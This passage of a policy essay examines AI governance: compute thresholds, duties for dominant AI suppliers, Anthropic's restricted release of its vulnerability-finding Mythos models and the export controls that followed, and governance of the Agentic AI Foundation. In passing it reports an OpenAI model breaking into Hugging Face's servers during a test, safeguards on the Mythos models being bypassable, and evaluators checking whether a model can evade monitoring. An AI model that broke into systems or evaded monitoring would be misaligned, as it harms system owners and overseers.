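Kaplan's disclosure is less damaging to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because a model can use fewer than 10^26 and still exceed it. The disclosure also doesn't settle whether the very largest models used more than 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and a reply points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

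The trend could still make any fixed threshold outdated. Suppose a worrying level of skill takes 3 × 10^25 operations to reach today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. A developer would need 10^25 operations next year and only about 3 × 10^24 the year after. The skill would be just as dangerous, but the developer would no longer trigger the presumption.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded from the same figures that the threshold should be lower, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most rivals'. McCandlish also said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the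 rules, presumably the one in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. A lower threshold would cover more such models for a while, but it would also cover more harmless ones.

Other technical measures have the same weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal ability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of this later training, which has its own risks.

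Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with evidence of whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI already contributes to building new models. That would measure danger better, but regulators would still need separate evidence of dependence, such as how many people use the model and how long they would take to switch.

### Six possible duties

A fair access duty would require the holder of an important capability to publish its conditions and treat similar customers alike. It could still refuse customers who are likely to misuse the capability, as long as it applied the same standard to everyone. Unequal treatment is hard to prove. A start-up that suspects its supplier of favouring a rival has to complain about the company it depends on, and the supplier can often give a plausible technical reason for the difference.

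A duty of continuity would require backup systems, tested recovery plans and perhaps a copy of the weights with a trustee who could run the model if the company collapsed. But keeping an old model available is expensive. A model that occupies 2,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $35 million a year to run. Customers may also be relying on a version with known faults. The duty should therefore last only as long as careful customers need to switch to another model.

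Requiring notice before withdrawal is therefore the less burdensome protection. Six months would have been enough for all 400 hospitals in the example. A developer that discovers a serious danger can't wait that long, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies and a duty to explain the decision publicly soon afterwards. Without that duty, a company could withdraw any inconvenient product by calling it an emergency.

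Outside testing deals mainly with danger. Anthropic has promised a voluntary version in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and to let them verify safety practices and report incidents. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes awkward. But if a government can require tests before release, it can delay a model for political reasons while claiming to be cautious.

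Incident reporting is useful both when a capability is dangerous and when people depend on it, and it costs less than the other duties. Companies fear that a report will give attackers ideas or plaintiffs evidence. Confidential reports to a regulator, published after the problem is fixed, would address most of that concern. The regulator could also have noticed that the word "not" was missing 20 times a day across hospitals, which no single hospital would have noticed.

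The sixth possibility is a public alternative, with the duty falling on the state. A consortium's model, such as Apertus, could fill this role for modest jobs, but a government that relied on one for demanding work in an emergency might find it inadequate.

All of these duties have fixed costs, which favour large companies. An annual compliance bill of $5 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. If the duties began only when a capability passed the four-question test, few small companies would have to pay. Designation may also entrench a company by giving the impression that the government will not let it fail. American payment systems get something close to that assurance along with their duties, but governments should avoid giving it to AI companies unintentionally.

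### The case for treating AI like a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want such rules for much of the industry. They describe AI as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in which a few companies dominate the lower layers and also compete in the upper ones. If one or two models serve a whole class of applications, every application inherits their flaws. A company that sells access to a model can also give its own applications better terms, or copy a customer's successful product.

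The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly bar cloud computing companies from owning businesses in the layers above. Their second-best option would let a company do both but require it to treat customers equally and publish its prices. They prefer separation because a regulator can quickly see whether a company owns a forbidden business, whereas checking for equal treatment requires continuous monitoring.

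They also propose interoperability rules, which make it easier to switch providers. Once American telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, people could change company without giving everyone they knew a new number. A common programming interface could similarly let a developer move an application from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting it. Interoperability doesn't exactly match any of the six duties, but it makes substitutes easier to use and so reduces the need for those duties.

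Critics expect utility rules to slow innovation, and AI changes far faster than railways and telephone networks did. A company that makes its own chips, cloud and models may also produce a better service because it can design them together. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that the benefits of combining chips and cloud are uncertain, and would not separate those two layers for now. But they argue that leaving a dominant supplier alone also slows innovation, because investors are reluctant to back an application if the company that supplies its model is likely to copy it. They add that waiting for the technology to settle would give the largest companies time to become strong enough to block any rules.

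That reply is better for cloud computing than for models. A new cloud company needs enormous capital, and customers who want to leave its rivals face fees, contracts and retraining. Models have proved easier to catch up with. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman himself describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat its American rivals with a fraction of their resources. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity skills by mid-2026.

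A delay of months is a long time for a hospital that loses its model overnight, even if a competition authority would consider it short. Requiring developers to give notice and make switching easy would address this problem without price controls or a forced break-up, at least while several developers can offer similar models. If one developer pulled so far ahead that no other could catch up within a year or two, the case for full utility rules on models would become much stronger.

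### The Public AI Network's three principles

The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public investment in AI, starts from the premise that regulation can restrain private companies but doesn't create anything for people to use instead. It compares regulation to a brake that gives citizens no way to steer, and notes that companies sometimes leave a regulated market. It wants public bodies and their allies to build AI systems on three principles.

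Public access means that tools people need to take part in public life should be available to everyone, free or at cost. Public accountability gives the public ultimate control over a system and a role in planning and maintaining it. The third principle, permanent public goods, requires funding to keep a system running and safeguards against privatization. The group compares such systems with libraries, power grids and the BBC.

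The first principle fills a gap in utility rules, because equal treatment does not help people who can't afford the price. But it fits poorly with a dangerous capability. The paper's case for universal access is about tools that people need in public life, and a tool for breaking into computers is not one of them, however powerful it is. Public accountability might still suit such a tool, with a public body deciding which hospitals and water companies may use it.

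Public control also needs an institution to exercise it, and in practice that will often be a government. Ministers can cut a budget, press a system's managers to produce flattering answers, or deny access to opponents. The Public AI Network says that "public" is wider than the state and includes citizens and public-spirited developers, but this remains an aspiration until there are rules for how they vote. An independent board with fixed terms and a budget set for several years would give a minister fewer ways to interfere. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest another form, a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government own together as a cooperative.

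Permanence is hard to promise when an AI model is out of date within two years, but an organisation with trained staff and the money to build the next version can last. For a capability that passes the four-question test, a public body might do better to spend its money on a tested fallback for the most essential tasks than on trying to match the leading companies at everything.

### A hosting site and an agent protocol

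The test also applies to platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face. Developers all over the world publish and download weights and datasets there, so dependence is high. Whether a substitute exists depends on what the user needs. A company that keeps its own copy of the weights is barely affected by an outage, but a company whose servers download the model at every startup cannot start them until the site returns. Nobody could quickly replace the site as a place to find new models, read their documentation and check their licences.

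Losing the Hugging Face site would mostly cause delay. Tampering would be worse, because an intruder could replace a popular file with a malicious one, and thousands of automatic downloads could spread it before anyone noticed. The OpenAI model's break-in makes this risk more than theoretical. Hugging Face should therefore report intrusions promptly, publish digital fingerprints so that users can detect altered files, and give long notice before removing lawful material for commercial reasons. Other institutions could keep copies of the most widely used files. Price regulation would add little while people can download most of the material for free.

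The site also publishes its own datasets, including The Stack, alongside other people's, so Narechania and Sitaraman's concern about favouritism applies in a mild form. A public rule for how the site ranks search results would address this concern. The AI Act's systemic-risk category does not cover any of this because it applies only to models. DORA could apply to a hosting site, but only if enough financial firms relied on it.

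The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to other software, is a different case. Many products may depend on it, but a protocol is a published set of instructions with no central server to fail. Its steward, the Linux Foundation, can't withdraw it from people who already use it, but could publish a new version that doesn't work with the old one. If 1,000 products each needed two days of reprogramming, that would take 2,000 working days, or about nine years for one person. A security flaw in the design would be more serious, because every product that followed the instructions correctly would share it.

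The steward therefore owes users advance notice of changes and a confidential way to report flaws. The protocol needs no rule on fair access, since anyone can implement it without permission. The companies behind the most popular agents may still refuse to connect to a particular product, and if they do, the duty to treat others fairly should fall on them.

### Who chose the users of Mythos?

Anthropic's flaw-finding models created both danger and dependence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. An attacker with the same model could have used such flaws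 to break into systems everywhere, so Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available.

Anthropic gave model access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By late May, according to its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found over ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and repairing them had become slower than finding them.

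The table shows how control over access changed.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
| 12 June | Nobody (Mythos 5 and Fable 5) | The US Commerce Department restricted foreign access, and Anthropic then switched both models off |
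| 26 June | "Certain trusted partners" (Mythos 5) | The Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The general public again (Fable 5) | The Commerce Department had lifted its controls the day before |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify, at three levels of access | Anthropic, through applications |

In April the test would have classed Mythos Preview as dangerous but not yet systemically important, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic had used it. Limited release was a reasonable response because it gave defenders time to repair their systems before others built similar models, which Anthropic expected to happen within 6 to 12 months.

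The choice of defenders is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is close to the questions about spread and severity and is a sensible basis for setting priorities. But the company did not publish its estimates for each organisation or the security requirements for new partners, or describe any way to appeal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access while a formal programme was still being prepared, though maintainers of open-source software did have a way to apply.

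A water company that lobbies poorly for access may still need the model as much as any other. Early access is also a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both among the first partners, sell security products, and their competitors had reason to ask why they had been left out. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used access to punish its own rivals, since Google was included from the start, but outsiders had no way to check.

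The US government then made the choice itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

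The controls lasted 18 days. Customers got no notice, and the department published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. Anthropic considered the reported weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected the government was singling it out. That remains speculation, but nobody could refute it because the order and its reasons were secret.

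The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, does not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). It was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded the department to lift the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

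The episode strongly supports the objection about political control, but it also weakens the idea that leaving matters to a company avoids the problem. The government may have had good reason to fear the safeguards' failure, but it could have responded with a narrower order, a published summary of the danger and a deadline for independent review. Its partial exemption on 26 June had the same weakness as Anthropic's original list, because the department chose "trusted partners" without publicly explaining how others could qualify. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

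Access became more regular in October, when Anthropic reorganised its security programme. Customers on any paid plan can apply to the reorganised programme (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). This is an improvement on private lobbying, although Anthropic still writes the conditions and judges the applications. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over its large security projects.

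Such a body could follow the Federal Reserve's standard for payment systems by publishing objective, risk-based conditions for access. It might rank applicants by how many people rely on their software, whether they have staff to repair the flaws they find, and how well they would protect the model. It could explain each refusal and let someone else hear appeals. It would have to keep some names and details secret, because a list of organisations still waiting for access would show attackers which targets were easier. An auditor could check those decisions in private, as auditors could for a restricted database. It could also require a government that wants to withdraw a model to show its evidence to a judge within days, but only if the legislature gave it that power.

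## How can companies take part without gaining control?

An independent body that decided who may use a dangerous model would need engineers who understand such models, most of whom work for AI companies. Shared datasets, standards and safety tools also depend on companies' help. Companies usually gain some influence in return, and the kind of influence depends on what they contribute.

| What a company gives | Example | How it can gain influence |
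|---|---|---|
| Money | Dues that AI companies pay to the Agentic AI Foundation | It gets a board seat, or can threaten to stop paying |
| Code | Osprey, which began as Discord's own software | The design suits its products, and its engineers know the code best |
| Data | Hashes that a few large platforms add to GIFCT's database | Its choices about what to include affect everyone who uses the data |
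| Compute | Google's sealed environment for confidential tests | It can decide what runs, when and at what price |
| Staff | Company engineers who maintain the Model Context Protocol | They accept or reject other people's changes |

Money is the most visible thing companies contribute, but it is often the easiest to replace because another funder can supply it. If the only three people who understand a program all work for one company, that company may have more power over it than a funder with a seat on the board. Rules about money and votes therefore limit only some of the ways a company can gain control.

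### Capture and openwashing

A nominally shared institution is captured when a few of its members or funders control it. A company that argues for its preferred design and wins has influence, but it hasn't captured the institution if the other members could have stopped it.

In 2007 the Swedish Standards Institute had to decide whether to support Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, as an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the vote, and the proposal passed. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and called the offer a mistake. The institute annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. The committee was easier to pack because any company could join by paying a fee.

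A company can also gain influence by providing money, even without a vote. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. There is no evidence that it broke the agreement, but its competitors did not have the same access. Readers of the original paper also could not take the funding into account.

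Openwashing means calling something open while withholding the parts or rights that would make it so. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source in 2023, but had not released the training data. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model, and barred people from using its output to improve competing language models. The Open Source Initiative objected that these terms did not meet its definition of open source.

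*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 40 systems described as open on 14 features, including their data, code, documentation and licences. Many offered little beyond the model weights. BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM that follows instructions, ranked near the top for openness and Llama 2 near the bottom. The open-source label also has legal value, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

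Chandrasekhar and Ávila also warn of "commonswashing". They fear that small countries will build datasets and open software in good faith, and that the largest AI companies will then put them into closed products.

Unlike openwashing, which concerns what a company releases, capture concerns who makes the decisions, so a project can be captured even if its licence is fully open source. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* describes many open-source projects as "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization". It accepts this for a product but calls it a liability for infrastructure, because companies will hesitate to build on something a competitor can change at will.

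### Who pays and who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Block gave goose, a framework for building AI agents, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents.

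The Agentic AI Foundation has four kinds of membership. These are the dues for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Membership | Dues | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected board seat, shared by all Gold members |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | No board seat, but members can nominate people to committees |
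| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement (2025). At these prices, they paid $2.8 million in total. The 18 Gold members at launch paid $3.6 million and shared one seat. Another 18 companies joined as Gold members in February 2026, which would bring the group's dues to $7.2 million without adding a seat.

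The same eight companies also control the committee that reviews new projects. According to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), the Technical Committee has one representative from each Platinum member. The Agentic AI Foundation tells applicants that a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members. It then needs the board's approval. At least five of the eight members must therefore vote yes, and an absence has the same effect as a no vote. This means four companies can keep a project from reaching the board, perhaps because it competes with their own products.

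So far, the committee has accepted projects from outside its own membership. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) accepted projects from Hugging Face and the Chinese company Alibaba, neither of which was a Platinum member, along with new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to ten. Rejected projects would be better evidence of bias, and the foundation promises to give reasons when it declines one.

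The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance (PQCA), another Linux Foundation fund, develops software meant to resist quantum computers and spreads technical votes more widely. Its *TAC Charter* limits top-paying members to seven representatives on the technical council, which also has one member from academia or research and one from each project that has been given a seat. If the AAIF adopted this pattern and gave all ten of its projects a seat, the Platinum companies would appoint 7 of 18 members instead of all 8. Some project representatives would probably work for the same companies, so the real change would be smaller.

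### What the rules leave to the board

The AAIF's membership benefits are subject to its charter, and the foundation can change those benefits. Related Linux Foundation funds show how much power a charter can give a board. The Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers AI projects for financial services, lets the board amend the charter if the Linux Foundation agrees. The LF AI & Data Foundation (2024) lets only its top-paying members serve as chair or treasurer. LF Edge (2021) keeps board meetings private unless the board decides otherwise.

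If the AAIF works in the same way, the Linux Foundation is the main check on eight companies that want to entrench their position. Nalley, who works for AWS, has chaired the AAIF's board since February 2026. Anyone may watch the Technical Committee's meetings, which the foundation records, but outsiders also have good reason to want to see how the board settles the budget.

In April 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation offered Platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" on its *Members* page. The Stack, a trade publication unrelated to the dataset of the same name, had quoted those words as what the eight companies were paying for. The foundation now offers Platinum members "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy, but still guarantees them seats.

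Other changes are more substantial. In *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) announced in June that members could propose and chair working groups. This includes Silver members, whereas in February the chairs came from Platinum and Gold companies. Pineda wants members to be "holding the pen". The groups do write proposals on subjects such as security and agents' identities, but the board and the Technical Committee decide what to do with them.

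Public-interest organisations have also joined. By October 2026, when membership reached 305, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had admitted the Gates Foundation as a Gold member. Mozilla and NIST, the US standards agency, joined as Associates. The Gates Foundation can therefore compete for the shared Gold seat, while NIST, as an Associate, has no vote. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, joined as a Silver member in February.

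### How independent is the Model Context Protocol?

The board has less power over existing projects than over new ones. According to the December 2025 announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog, the board is responsible for the budget, recruiting members and approving new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. The eight Platinum companies therefore can't order the maintainers to change how MCP handles a password, but they can still decide whether to pay for a security review or admit a rival protocol.

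Under the original governance proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the Lead Maintainers could veto any decision and appoint or remove the Core Maintainers, who guide the protocol's development. The first two Lead Maintainers were David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP at Anthropic. When Anthropic donated the protocol, it said this governance model would not change. That protected MCP from control by the new board, but the donation did not by itself take power away from Anthropic's engineers.

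The group has since widened. In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced that Clare Liguori of AWS had become a Core Maintainer and Den Delimarsky a Lead Maintainer. Under the project's rules, a change in governance requires at least five days for comments, a recorded vote of the Core Maintainers and approval from LF Projects, a company within the Linux Foundation. The recorded vote lets outsiders see whether maintainers from one employer always vote together.

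The foundation has also introduced a test for one-company control. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes a new Sandbox phase for young projects, including those whose founding company still writes most of the code. To advance, a project needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations, contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan. If it does not apply within 12 months, the Technical Committee considers archiving it.

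The two-organisation requirement is sensible, but a project can easily meet it while still depending on one company. If one company makes 990 changes to a project and another makes 10, two organisations have contributed, but the first could still stop development by reassigning its staff. A better test would be whether anyone outside the company can approve changes, and whether the project could publish a new version without the company. Surtani describes the threshold as a judgement call and invites people to challenge it.

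### Do guaranteed seats secure commitment?

Companies have good reasons to want a vote. They want a say in how a foundation spends their money, and they don't want to build products on a standard that rivals could change to their disadvantage. A standard for AI agents also depends on the big companies more than most shared resources do. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't support it, few developers will use it, even if the foundation wrote it fairly.

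Nalley's best example is MCP Apps, an extension launched on 26 January 2026 that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, building on OpenAI's software and a community project, and ChatGPT, Claude and two other products soon supported it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance with making this possible. That governance may have helped, but the foundation was only seven weeks old at the launch, and OpenAI had adopted MCP well before the foundation existed. The two companies evidently had reasons to cooperate without a shared board.

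The eight Platinum members also compete with one another, so none of them can easily use the foundation against the rest. This protection is weaker when their interests coincide. For example, all eight could lose business if agents had to ask users before every purchase, and users have no guaranteed seat from which to defend such a proposal. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on.

The AAIF's own finances weaken the case for giving funders nearly every seat. Eighteen companies each paid $200,000 at the launch for a share in one seat, and eighteen more did so within three months, so a guaranteed vote is not necessary to attract money. It may be necessary to attract Google or OpenAI, but the $350,000 such a company pays is only about what it might pay one senior engineer for a year. The engineers and products these companies provide are a better sign of commitment, but neither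 these nor the money explain why the companies need eight guaranteed seats when everyone else shares one.

### Voting on an 11-seat board

Adding a few public members to a board that companies control may change very little. Suppose a board of 11 runs a shared safety test, with eight seats for companies that fund the test and three for public members, such as a university, a consumer group and a public agency. The companies propose letting a developer keep a bad result secret for a year. The proposal passes by eight votes to three, with all the public members against it.

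The eight companies that provide funding hold 73 percent of the votes, so they can pass a decision on their own under a simple majority. They can also do so under a two-thirds rule, which requires eight votes, if they all agree. If the charter requires separate majorities of at least five of the eight funders and two of the three public members, the companies also need the support of two public members.

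| Rule | Votes needed | Can the funders pass a proposal alone? | Who can block a proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 of 11 | Yes, with two votes to spare | Any six members |
| Two-thirds | 8 of 11 | Yes, if all eight agree | Any four members |
| Three-quarters | 9 of 11 | No, they need one public member | Any three members |
| Separate majorities | 5 of 8 funders and 2 of 3 public members | No, they need two public members | Any four funders or any two public members |

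Separate majorities also protect the funders. If the public members propose publishing every result immediately and persuade four companies, they have seven of the 11 votes but only half of the funders, so the proposal fails. This protection may make the rule easier for companies to accept.

Requiring separate majorities of funders and public members makes deadlock more likely. A budget backed by nine of the 11 members would fail if they were the eight funders and only one public member. If the charter stops spending when the board can't agree, two public members who block a budget could close the test by accident, and four companies could do so deliberately. A charter can avoid this by continuing last year's budget until the board approves a new one. It can also require separate majorities only for decisions that could change who controls the resource, such as amending the charter or choosing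 a new steward, and leave routine spending to a simple majority.

The rule also gives companies more reason to try to influence the public members. A company needs to win over only two people, and might already fund their research. The funders therefore shouldn't choose the public members or be able to remove them. Universities, user groups and public agencies could each elect one, and the shared budget could pay for their time so that they don't need a sponsor.

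### Letting companies choose the questions

The Structural Genomics Consortium limits companies' influence in a different way. Charities, public funders and the drug company GSK launched it in 2003, and other drug companies joined later. Its scientists, based at universities including Oxford and Toronto, work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins that medicines might act on. Funders sit on the board and nominate proteins for a shared list. The scientists put the structures in a public database without patenting them. A company can use a structure to design and patent a medicine, but so can its competitors.

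Companies might hesitate to nominate proteins for the Structural Genomics Consortium to study, because their choices would reveal what medicines they were working on. *Open Data Partnerships Between Firms and Universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) found that the consortium solved this by acting as a go-between. It combined the nominations, so each company could say what it needed without telling its rivals. This gave companies a reason to pay for research they would not own.

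A speech dataset could work in much the same way. Companies that paid for it could nominate languages or accents, and the steward would publish the recordings under the same licence for everyone, provided the speakers agreed.

Safety tests are harder to protect from company influence than protein research, because an AI company may lose customers when testers describe its model correctly. A drug company loses nothing from a correct description of a protein. If an AI company helps choose what to test, it can favour problems that its model has already overcome. Letting companies add topics but not remove any would help, though their topics could still crowd out others. If there is money for 20 topics a year and companies nominate 18, only two places remain for everyone else. The steward could reserve half the places for topics from public members and choose the final questions itself.

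### Letting a public agency set the terms

NIST, the US standards agency, set up a consortium on AI safety in 2024 and still runs it, though its purpose has changed. Organisations apply by letter, stating what expertise, products, data or models they would contribute. NIST selects members and sets the focus areas, and each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement. Members may also provide infrastructure or meeting space. NIST doesn't promise to use everything they offer, so a large contribution doesn't give a member control over decisions.

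This arrangement protects the consortium from its members but not from the government. NIST says its activities may change with US government priorities, and they have. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a new version of the members' agreement dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. By October 2026, NIST described the consortium's aim as a science of measuring "super intelligence". A university that had joined to study fairness could object or leave, but it could not vote against the change.

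These research agreements also favour organisations with money to spare. Under US law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such a partnership, but it can't pay the partners. A large AI company can lend two engineers for a year, while a small charity may have to choose between taking part and doing its ordinary work. NIST gives the full list of activities and their results to members, so outsiders can't easily check whose contributions shaped the work. Publishing that list and offering small members separate grants would reduce both problems, though neither would stop a new administration from changing what the partnership works on.

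### Clauses to agree before the money arrives

The founders of a shared project can protect it with rules about its name, licences and funding. These rules are easiest to agree on at the start, before anyone knows who will want to break them. Surtani similarly argues that neutral governance is easy to set up while a software project is young but becomes difficult to add later.

If a neutral body owns a project's trademark, a company can't use the name to keep the project's users after its contributors leave. In 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, which had run the free office software OpenOffice.org. Many of its developers left and continued working on a copy of the code. Oracle kept the name, so the developers had to release their version under a new one, LibreOffice, and persuade people that it was the true successor. According to MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*, MCP's legal home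 is now an entity under LF Projects. As long as that entity also controls the name, Anthropic can't decide on its own which products may be marketed as compatible with MCP.

A company that lets everyone build on its work under an irrevocable licence cannot later withdraw that permission. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular program for managing cloud servers, from an open-source licence to one that restricts competitors. It could do this because outside contributors had given it broad rights over their code. But it could not withdraw the open licence from earlier versions, and other developers used one of them to start a rival, OpenTofu. A shared project should therefore have contributors license their work to everyone on the same terms, without giving one company a special right to change them. Contributors to MCP use the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable.

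Disclosing conflicts of interest reveals influence that outsiders couldn't otherwise see. Board members and maintainers would publish who employs them, who funds their research and which products they have a stake in. A test's steward would also publish who paid for the questions and who has seen them. Under that rule, FrontierMath's contributors would have known about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote any problems. On some matters, a person with a conflict should not vote. On the 11-seat board, however, all eight funders might have a stake in how the test reports bad results. If they all stepped aside, three members would remain, so the charter has to let those three decide or send the question to an outside panel.

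A cap on each funder's share of the budget weakens any one funder's threat to leave. If a company supplies $2 million of a $4 million budget, half the staff could lose their jobs if it leaves, and managers will think about that before they publish a result that embarrasses the company. A 20 percent cap would limit the loss to $800,000 and require at least five funders. The rule must count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one funder, or a company could get around the cap by paying through several of them. But a strict cap could force a small project to close before it finds other support. The library of tests for Inspect, for instance, has relied almost entirely on the UK government. A cap that starts at 100 percent and falls over five years would give such a project time to find other funders, and a reserve fund would help if the main funder left early.

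Reciprocity rules prevent companies from using a resource heavily while others pay for it. Licences such as NOODL apply such rules to datasets. Chandrasekhar and Ávila point to Wikipedia, which charges AI companies for a convenient data feed while leaving its text under an open licence. Payment should entitle companies only to the service, because if those that contribute more also get more seats on the governing body, they could gain control through a rule meant to stop free-riding.

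The right to fork lets members who think a company has taken over leave with the code and continue the project, so a majority can't trap them. That possibility may also make the company more careful. To fork in practice, members need an open licence, the documentation, the test results and any data they may lawfully copy. For an AI model, they also need training checkpoints to avoid repeating the whole training run. Unhappy members can't all be allowed to leave with a copy of a secret test or a database of extremist content. The charter for such a resource could instead let a supermajority of public members transfer it to another qualified steward if an independent reviewer confirms that the current one has broken its duties.

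A board controlled by funders can remove any of these protections if it can amend the charter by an ordinary vote. The charter should therefore require separate majorities, public notice and the consent of an outside body to change them. The Linux Foundation is that outside body for its finance fund, but it too depends on corporate members. A university or public trustee could fill the role with less reason to please the companies on the board.

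## What may competitors share under competition law?

The companies on a shared project's board are often rivals, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even if the project's charter allows it and their intentions are good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. It held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that people who believe this should take their argument to Congress.

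The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". An AI company that decides by itself to hold back a dangerous model does not break this rule. If it and a rival promise to wait for each other, they have made an agreement and may have broken the law. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can all sue companies. Customers and competitors can too, and can recover three times what they lost.

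### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including most agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Better or cheaper products count as benefits to competition, but Just Security warns that public-safety arguments do not fare well even under the rule of reason. If a shared test helps small developers convince hospitals that their models are reliable, the hospitals get more choice, which a court can take into account. It is less clear that a court could count prevented cyberattacks as a benefit.

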